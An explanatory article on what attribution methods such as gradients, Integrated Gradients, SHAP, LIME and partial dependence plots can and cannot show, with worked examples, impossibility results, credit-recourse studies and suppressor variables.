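# What saliency maps, feature attributions and partial dependence plots can and cannot explain on images, time series and tabular data

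## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

Post-hoc explanation methods describe how a trained machine-learning model behaves, without changing the model. Most give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. Others plot how predictions vary as one part of the input varies. People use these methods when a model is too large to understand from its parameters, as neural networks and large collections of decision trees usually are.

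### Models, features and inputs

A model here is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers on examples with known outcomes until the function's outputs come close to those outcomes, with the aim that they will also be close for new cases. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that takes the characteristics of a patient in critical care, such as age and existing conditions, and predicts an outcome such as death. Each characteristic is a feature, and the output for one patient is a prediction. When a model chooses among several classes, $f$ usually stands for the score of one class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one explanation for "dog" and another for "cat".

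An attribution score is the number a method gives a feature to express how much it contributed to one prediction. A saliency map shows these scores as colours over an image or a time series. Both are local explanations because they concern one case, such as a patient or a picture. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, for instance with a single importance score for "age" across all patients.

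What counts as a feature depends on the data. In a table, each feature is a named column, and there may be ten or a few hundred of them. Columns often depend on one another, as height and weight do, and a person looking at one row of a loan table can rarely tell whether it contains evidence for a default. In an image, each feature is a pixel, so a 100 by 100 picture has 10,000 features. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and a single pixel means nothing on its own, but anyone can see whether a saliency map highlights the dog in a photo. In a time series, each feature is one variable at one time step, so a ten-second electrocardiogram with twelve leads and 500 readings a second has 60,000 features. Successive readings depend heavily on each other, and the relevant pattern may be a rhythm rather than a value at any one moment. Outside a few fields such as cardiology, hardly anyone can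 find the evidence in a trace by eye.

### Scores from slopes

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to one feature:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient with respect to feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a very small amount and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for an image classifier. They approximated the network near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the gradients, then took the absolute value of each weight and kept the largest across each pixel's three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the class score most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

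A gradient measures the slope at only one point, so it can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to $x$.

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a different score, gradient times input:

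$$x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Researchers first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input because it made saliency maps look sharper. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, offer a better reason, using a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first supplies \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second supplies \$10,000. Multiplying the gradient by the input reverses the ranking because it measures how much each existing investment contributes to the total, not the effect of adding another dollar.

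A baseline is the input, or set of inputs, against which a method compares the input it explains. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people make a similar comparison whenever they assign blame, because they tacitly imagine the situation without the cause. For image networks, they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. No baseline is neutral in every respect. For example, black can be an object's actual colour, and a baseline age of zero describes a newborn.

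Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues built on this idea, averages the slope over the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer takes 20 to 300 small steps along the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradients at those steps, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled. For the function that goes flat at 1, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ its full score of 1. A feature whose value equals its baseline always scores exactly zero, so with a black baseline, black pixels score zero even if the network relies on them.

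Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the model's output for the input $x$ minus its output for the baseline $x'$. When the baseline is a set of inputs, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) replaces $f(x')$ with the average output over that set. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so two methods can both satisfy it even if their scores differ for every feature.

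Grad-CAM applies gradients inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network, the kind for which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method, turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, in which each cell records how strongly some learned pattern is present at that place. With $A^k$ for the $k$-th map in the last convolutional layer, $Z$ for its number of cells and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, the method computes

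$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average slope of the class score with respect to map $k$. The method adds the maps using these weights, then applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero so that only evidence for the class remains. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches over the picture. The grid can show that the score for "tiger cat" comes from the region where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show whether the score depends on the stripes.

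### Scores from taking features away

One can also do without slopes, take a feature out, and see what happens. Occlusion, or single-feature removal, replaces feature $i$ by its baseline value and records the drop:

$$f(x)-f(x \text{ with } x_i = x'_i)$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output. The result depends on the size of the covered area. When Ancona and colleagues ran the procedure with grey squares of several sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares.

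A photograph with a grey square in it is an off-distribution input, one unlike any the model saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop because the picture is unfamiliar, not because the covered part carried evidence. One remedy, described in the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), is to fill the covered part with plausible content from a generative model. Tables have the same problem, but it is harder to see. The online textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. Setting height to two metres in every record makes some records describe a two-metre person who weighs less than 50 kilograms.

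Shapley values extend removal from single features to all combinations. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output at the moment of its arrival. Then average over all possible orders. If $F$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score is

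$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values the basis of SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method for tables. They proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

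The theorem does not specify $v$, and most models cannot run with blanks in the input. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known values. They estimate it with a shortcut that assumes independent features and in effect fills the blanks with values from other records. Sarpong and Commey note that the exact definition and the shortcut give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent. The shortcut can also produce implausible records, such as a two-metre person who weighs 50 kilograms. The number of subsets is another obstacle. With 20 columns there are already more than a million, so software uses samples or faster formulas for particular types of model.

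LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For an image it works like this. Software cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies in which a random selection of patches is grey. It runs the classifier on every copy, and then fits a linear function $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from the list $z'$ of which patches were present:

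$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The weight $\pi_x$ makes close copies count for more, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. For text, the procedure uses words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and that no linear function will describe a model well where it is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

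Concept-based attribution measures how much a prediction depends on a human-named concept, such as "striped", rather than on a single input feature. It represents the concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. A partial dependence plot covers a whole dataset instead of a single input. It shows how the model's average prediction changes as an analyst sets one feature to each of a range of values in every record.

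### One function, several scores

A small model shows how much these definitions differ. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with input $(2,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Method | Calculation for $x_1$ | Scores for $(x_1,x_2)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=3$ | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Gradient times input | $2\times 3$ | (6, 6) | 12 |
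| Integrated Gradients | $2\times$ the average of $3\alpha$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Shapley values | average of 0 ($x_1$ arrives first) and 6 ($x_1$ arrives last) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Single-feature removal | $f(2,3)-f(0,3)=6-0$ | (6, 6) | 12 |

Every row is correct. If the first feature rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3, as the gradient indicates. If either feature drops to zero, the output falls from 6 to 0, so removal gives each feature 6. Those scores add up to 12, so someone who wants to divide the output of 6 into shares will prefer 3 each. LIME's coefficients range from 3 to 6, depending on how it weights the samples. A linear function fitted with equal weights to the four combinations of present and absent features has coefficients (3, 3), which approach (6, 6) as the neighbourhood narrows around the input.

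The baseline matters as much as the method. With a baseline of $(1,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (2, 3). The second feature now ranks above the first, though the model and the input are the same.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule behind the table. It splits a model's output into the effects each feature has alone and joint effects, which exist only through a combination of features, such as the product $x_1x_2$. Removal assigns the whole of a joint effect to every feature involved, Shapley values divide it equally, and Integrated Gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^2x_2$ at the same input, where the output is 12, removal gives (12, 12), Shapley values give (6, 6), and Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4). Sundararajan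 and colleagues give a more extreme example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first feature, because that feature alone determines the output all along the path, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Ancona and colleagues proved that attribution methods that compare an input with a baseline all give the same scores when the model is linear, because its inputs have no joint effects. Real networks are nonlinear and do have joint effects, so the scores can differ. On an image of a handwritten zero, they found that Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while single-pixel occlusion did not. When they blanked pixels in the order each method ranked them, the occlusion ranking changed the output more for about the first 20 pixels,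 and the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it more after that. They interpret this to mean that the pixels in the middle matter little individually but a lot together.

Which of these definitions is right depends on what the user wants to know. Deng and colleagues propose that a method should allocate every effect exactly once, and only to the features that take part in it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet this criterion, while removal fails because it counts joint effects several times. That failure matters to a user who wants to divide a total among features, but not to one who wants to know what would happen without a feature. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) draws a comparison with computability, which several mathematicians formalised independently. Their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which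 was good reason to think they had captured the idea. Attempts to formalise "important for the prediction" have instead produced definitions that are not equivalent. Bordt and colleagues conclude that each method should come with the specific question it is meant to answer, much as statisticians treat the mean and the median as two useful summaries rather than competing ones.

### What users want to know

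In practice the question often goes unstated, and people who ask why a model made a prediction may want quite different things.

Some people want to know what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a loan applicant who wonders whether a higher credit score would alter the predicted risk of default, and an engineer who suspects that a network uses a watermark on X-rays. The answer depends only on the model, so anyone with access to it can find out by running it again on a changed input.

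A scientist looking for genes related to a disease wants to know which features are associated with the outcome in the data. This requires the data as well as the model's formula, because an accurate model can give weight to a feature that has no statistical relation to the outcome, as Haufe and colleagues show.

The user may instead want to know about causes in the world. A hospital that looks for treatments in the explanation of a mortality model assumes that changing a feature would change the patient's outcome, not only the prediction. But a symptom can be excellent evidence of a genetic condition, and relieving the symptom will lower the predicted risk without changing the condition. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such goals require knowledge of the causal roles that features play in the process behind the data, which current attribution methods cannot supply. The chapter on partial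 dependence makes the same distinction for its curves, which are causal for the model but not necessarily for the world.

Finally, a doctor may want to know whether a particular prediction is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" marked as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. The doctor has to compare these attributions with their own medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. Attribution scores contain no information about the true diagnosis, and a wrong prediction can rest on sensible symptoms. The comparison can still help, though more readily in judging the model as a whole than a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and the explanation showed a problem that the accuracy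 figure had not revealed. One of the high-scoring words was "Posting", which came from the message header. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The header word was useful because the explanation was accurate about the model but clashed with what a sensible reader would expect. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, and "plausibility" for how well it agrees with what a person expects the model to use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language software, shows how one can occur without the other. If developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier, it will produce convincing reasons that may have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision. The worst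 case may be a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often score it by the overlap between the highlighted parts of an input and the parts that people marked as evidence. This overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. A test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box around the butterfly would penalise the method, even though the network may well have used the leaf. Ancona and colleagues warn of the same bias when people judge maps by eye, because they favour methods that match their expectations over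 methods that may reflect the network more closely. The bias is strongest with images, because people often have their own opinion about where the evidence is.

Faithfulness is also hard to test, as the product $x_1x_2$ shows. All five sets of scores in the table are exact calculations from the model, but they represent different aspects of its behaviour, so researchers must choose an aspect before they can rank the scores by faithfulness. Nobody can check the scores for a large network against its formula by hand, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models, so validation remains an open problem.

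## Does an attribution score tell you what happens if the feature changes?

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do not reliably show whether changing a feature would change the model's output, or in which direction. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the model can be any member of a moderately flexible class, such as neural networks, no rule for inferring this from the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. A loan applicant who sees that "credit score" contributed strongly to a refusal will probably make the unsafe inference that a different credit score would change the decision, and that the attribution's sign shows the direction.

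### Models that share a score

One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 0.5. Model A is $f(t)=2t$. Model B rises with slope 6 until $t=0.25$, then falls with slope −2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope along the path by the distance of 0.5. The average slope is 2 for both models, so both get a score of 1. Shapley values with the same baseline also give 1, as does any complete method, because when there is only one feature, its score must equal the whole difference in output.

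If the feature rises to 0.6, model A's output rises to 1.2 and model B's falls to 0.8. The table also includes two models for which the feature's attribution score is zero, although one ignores the feature and the other reacts to it strongly.

| Model | Slope below and above $t=0.25$ | Output at 0.5 | Score | Output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 6 and −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
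| C | 6 and −6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| D | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score compares the input with the baseline, but the applicant is asking what would happen if the input changed slightly. As Bordt and colleagues explain in statistical terms, very different functions can have the same score, just as very different datasets can have the same mean.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the step from a score to a conclusion as a hypothesis test, much like a medical test that infers a disease from a blood value. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models whose output rises when feature $i$ rises by up to some amount $\delta$, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those whose output falls. A test is a function $h$ that takes the attribution scores $\phi(f,x)$ and returns the probability of answering "falls". Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for models in $\mathcal{F}_0$, and sensitivity is the same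 for models in $\mathcal{F}_1$, each taken at the model where the test does worst:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}h(\phi(f,x))$$

A perfect test has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$, which add up to 1.

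The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. In symbols, completeness is $\sum_i \phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X')]$, where $X'$ is an input drawn at random from the baseline. Linearity means that the scores of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores, $\phi(af+bg,x)=a\,\phi(f,x)+b\,\phi(g,x)$. What matters for the proof is the consequence for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$. For these, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give each feature the score its own function would get alone:

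$$\phi_i(f,x)=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(X'_i)\big]$$

There are two further conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, so that $P(|X'_i-x_i|>\delta)>0$. And the class of possible models must be rich enough that knowing a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood does not settle its values outside. Piecewise linear functions with a few bends already have this freedom, and neural networks have far more. Under these conditions, every test satisfies

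$$\mathrm{Sens}(h)+\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1$$

so its guaranteed performance is no better than that of a biased coin.

The proof generalises models A and B. The score also depends on the average of $f_i$ over the baseline, part of which lies farther from the input. Whatever the behaviour of $f_i$ near the input, raising or lowering the function farther away can give the score any value without changing that behaviour. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical scores for every feature, so the test must return "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$.

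For SHAP, the theorem covers the common version that fills in missing features with values from other records. It does not cover the plain gradient or the usual form of LIME, because neither satisfies completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive, and builds a model's attribution from the attributions of very simple on-off functions. A method without completeness falls outside the theorem, but showing that its scores predict the effect of changing a feature requires a separate argument.

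### Advice on how to change a decision

Researchers call a way to turn a refusal into an approval "recourse", and Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to it. If a test cannot reliably distinguish a model whose output rises with a feature from one whose output falls, an applicant cannot rely on it to decide whether to raise or lower that feature.

US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and lenders typically pick these with SHAP or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each person the model turned down. They then checked whether changing any one of those features, within limits such as "age cannot be changed", would lead to approval. With logistic regression on the credit-scoring company FICO's dataset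 of 5,842 people, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations listed no feature that could change the decision on its own.

Only 41.0% of the rejected applicants could have gained approval by changing one feature, so even an ideal list could not have included a useful feature for the other 59.0%. Of all rejected applicants, 36.8% had to change several features at once, and 22.2% could do nothing. SHAP's list included a useful feature for 22.7% of rejected applicants, a little over half of those for whom one existed, and LIME's did for 7.3%, less than a fifth. The result was worse on a smaller dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, where 74.2% of rejected applicants could have gained approval by changing one feature, but SHAP's four features never included one that would have worked. Leaving out features that nobody can change helped, but 65.1% of the SHAP lists still had nothing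 useful on them.

The lists fail because a feature can contribute a lot to a refusal but be impossible to change, or because the largest feasible change can be too small to cross the approval threshold. These failures are not instances of the theorem. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and passes the sum through an increasing function, so each feature's effect has the same direction everywhere.

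The kind of failure the theorem describes occurred when Cheon and colleagues explained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations. One applicant with an income of 4,100 could get approval by changing it, but only by earning at least 581 less. Another was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not. If an explanation lists "credit utilization" without an amount or a direction, this person could easily choose the wrong value.

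### Features the model should ignore

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark on X-rays wants to know whether the prediction depends on it at all. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same limit applies to this question. The feature has a score of zero for both models C and D in the table, yet model C's output drops by 0.6 when the feature rises by 0.1. A large score doesn't prove local dependence either, because a function can rise between the baseline and the input but be flat around the input.

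Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a case in which this fails. The data points lie on a ring in the plane, and the function varies with both coordinates along the ring, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point. To compute SHAP values, software mixes coordinates from different records, and most of these mixtures fall off the ring. The researchers chose the function's values there so that the effects cancel.

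An analyst can fix this by shuffling each column of the table independently, computing SHAP values for the shuffled records, and averaging their absolute values for each feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's average is small, removing that feature has little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly. But the guarantee is about averages, so a feature that matters only for a rare kind of patient can still have a small average.

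### Does this happen in trained models?

A reasonable objection is that the theorem covers only a test's worst case. On its own, it shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but not how common they are. Training does not select for functions that make SHAP misleading, and the ones it produces may be much better behaved than model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight tabular and image datasets using ROC curves, which plot a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold for a positive answer changes. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal, the line expected from random guessing. The researchers also proved an average-case version of the limit, which averages over a distribution of models instead of considering the worst one.

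On average, how well an Integrated Gradients score predicts the effect of changing a feature depends on how often the model changes direction between the baseline and the input. In a simple calculation, the path from the baseline to the input is divided into equal stretches, each with a slope of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss, and the last stretch continues past the input. With one stretch, the sign of the score always matches the sign of the slope at the input. With three stretches, they match 75% of the time, falling to 64% with nine and 54% with 101. Slopes in a trained network are not independent coin tosses, so these percentages are not estimates for real models, but they show that many changes of direction are enough to make the score a poor guide, even without an adversary.

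Later theoretical work largely supports the negative result and clarifies the role of complexity. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) responds to the complaint that earlier counterexamples to SHAP used artificial models with a few discrete outputs. It constructs a family of continuous regression models whose SHAP scores are still misleading. These models are even Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast their output can change. But they are still hand-made, so they address the complaint about discrete outputs better than the one about how often such failures occur.

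*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user can rule out after seeing an explanation. The paper starts with all the models in a class that make the given prediction, then keeps only those that would also receive the given explanation. The explanation is informative if, with some probability, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the full set can. SHAP does not meet even this weak requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. It fails even for additive models built from such trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly, because the contribution at one value of a feature does not determine its contribution at other values. Adding any finite number of explanations does not help.

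SHAP becomes informative when the user knows that the tree is no deeper than some fixed limit. It is unclear how much this helps in practice, because the proof relies on a sample large enough to use up all the leaves of the tree, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They also require certainty, which is more than most users need, and they accept that explanations remain useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code. Their results are a problem mainly for someone who must rely on one explanation of one decision, such as a rejected applicant.

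The objection that the theorem describes only the worst case has some force, since nobody has shown that scores for a typical trained network are as misleading as the theorem allows. But the objection doesn't give the user a reason to trust a particular score. That would require evidence that the model is simple near that input, and getting the evidence means running the model on changed inputs, which already shows the user what happens if the feature changes.

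### Linear models, gradients and repeated queries

The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slopes are the same everywhere. If $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the score is $w_i$ times the difference between the feature's value and its average baseline value, so dividing by that difference recovers the slope. Without the division, the score can have the opposite sign from the slope. For example, if more income would raise an applicant's prediction, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative score for income.

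By definition, the gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes for an infinitesimal change in the feature. In the example it is 2 for model A and −2 for model B. But it guarantees nothing at any fixed distance from the input. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the size of the slope is limited, but become informative if the rate at which the slope changes is also limited. If the slope $g$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a move of size $s$ in one feature will change the output in the predicted direction as long as $s<2|g|/\beta$. With a slope of −2 and $\beta=10$, that covers moves smaller than 0.4, but few users of a neural network know a useful value of $\beta$.

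For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that differ in the relevant way. Cheon and colleagues turn this into a score for recourse, the share of feasible changes to a feature that lead to approval. In their example, a model turns down a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. The calculation incorporates known links between features, for example that an applicant who builds a longer account history also gets older.

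Testing changes to a feature takes computing time. Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 feasible changes per feature. If at least 1% of the feasible changes led to approval, 500 samples would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 model evaluations for ten features, which is easy for a small tabular model. At the same rate of 2,000 per feature, an image with 10,000 pixels would need 20 million, so for images it makes more sense to test one meaningful region, such as the watermark.

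Combinations of features are harder to search. In the FICO data, more than a third of rejected applicants had to change at least two features at once. With 43 features and ten candidate values for each, there are about 90,000 ways to change a pair. That is still manageable, but the number grows so fast with each feature added to the combination that an exhaustive search soon becomes impossible.

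## Does a high score mean the feature is related to the outcome?

A feature can get a high attribution score even if it has no statistical relation to the outcome, because an accurate model may use it to cancel noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading can mean different things in a young and an old patient. A model that corrects for age predicts the disease better, although age alone does not predict the disease.

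### How the noise cancels

Let $y$ be the outcome, 1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and let $d$ be a disturbance that is independent of $y$, such as the part of blood pressure that comes from age. The model has two features:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The perfect predictor is $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, because the disturbance cancels and only $y$ remains. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance.

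For an ill patient with $d=3$, the features are 4 and 3. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give them scores of 4 and −3, which add up to the correct output of 1. For an ill patient with $d=-3$, the features are −2 and −3 and the scores are −2 and 3. The prediction is correct again, but now the suppressor appears to be evidence for the disease and the informative feature evidence against it.

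Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more realistic version, in which the second feature measures the disturbance imperfectly. The noise in $x_1$ has standard deviation $s_1$, the suppressor $x_2$ has standard deviation $s_2$, and the correlation between the two is $c$. Apart from a constant factor, the best possible classifier is the sign of

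$$f(x)=x_1-k\,x_2,\qquad k=c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The term $k\,x_2$ is the best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ given $x_2$, and the classifier subtracts it. If $x_2$ is uncorrelated with that noise, its weight is zero. With $s_1=1$ and $c=0.8$, using the suppressor $x_2$ raises accuracy from 84% to 95%, so any training procedure that rewards accuracy will favour using it.

The suppressor can have a larger weight than $x_1$. With $s_1^2=1$, $s_2^2=0.15$ and $c=-0.8$, its weight is about twice as large, which Wilming and colleagues take as a warning against trusting only the top-ranked features. This result depends on the units, because the suppressor always has the smaller weight in this two-feature problem if an analyst rescales both features to the same spread. But its score can still be larger for an individual case, as it is for the patient with $d=-3$.

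### Which methods give the suppressor a score

Wilming and colleagues derived the results of common methods for this classifier. The table gives them for $f(x)=x_1-k\,x_2$ and a baseline of zero.

| Method | Calculation for the suppressor $x_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope with respect to $x_2$ | $-k$ |
| LIME | slope of the fitted linear function | proportional to $-k$ |
| Integrated Gradients; SHAP with values from other records | weight times value | $-k\,x_2$ |
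| SHAP with conditional expectations | half the change in expected output when $x_2$ becomes known after $x_1$ | generally not zero |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling the column | $2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Partial dependence plot | slope of the curve | $-k$ |
| Linear activation pattern | covariance of $x_2$ with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | average output among records with a given $x_2$ | 0 everywhere |
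| FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) | how much that average varies | 0 |

The linear activation pattern gives $x_2$ a score of zero because $x_2$ has zero covariance with the output. This covariance is the covariance of $x_2$ with $x_1$, which is $c\,s_1s_2$, minus $k$ times the variance of $x_2$, which is $s_2^2$. The two terms are equal, so they cancel. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of correlations in the training data, which the gradient ignores.

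The conditional version of SHAP, which accounts for correlations by using the expected output given the known values, still gives the suppressor a score. For the ill patient with features 4 and 3, suppose $d$ has a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. If $x_2$ becomes known first, the expected output stays at 0, and learning $x_1$ then raises it to 1. If $x_1$ becomes known first, the expected output rises to 0.42, and learning $x_2$ then raises it to 1. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 0.29 for the suppressor, $x_2$, and 0.71 for $x_1$.

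### Tests with known evidence

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, looked for the same effect in images of 8 by 8 pixels. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Two blobs on the left side of the image indicated the class, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A distractor, whose strength varied at random, overlapped the upper left blob and appeared in the upper right corner. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one, even though the upper right corner contained no information about the class.

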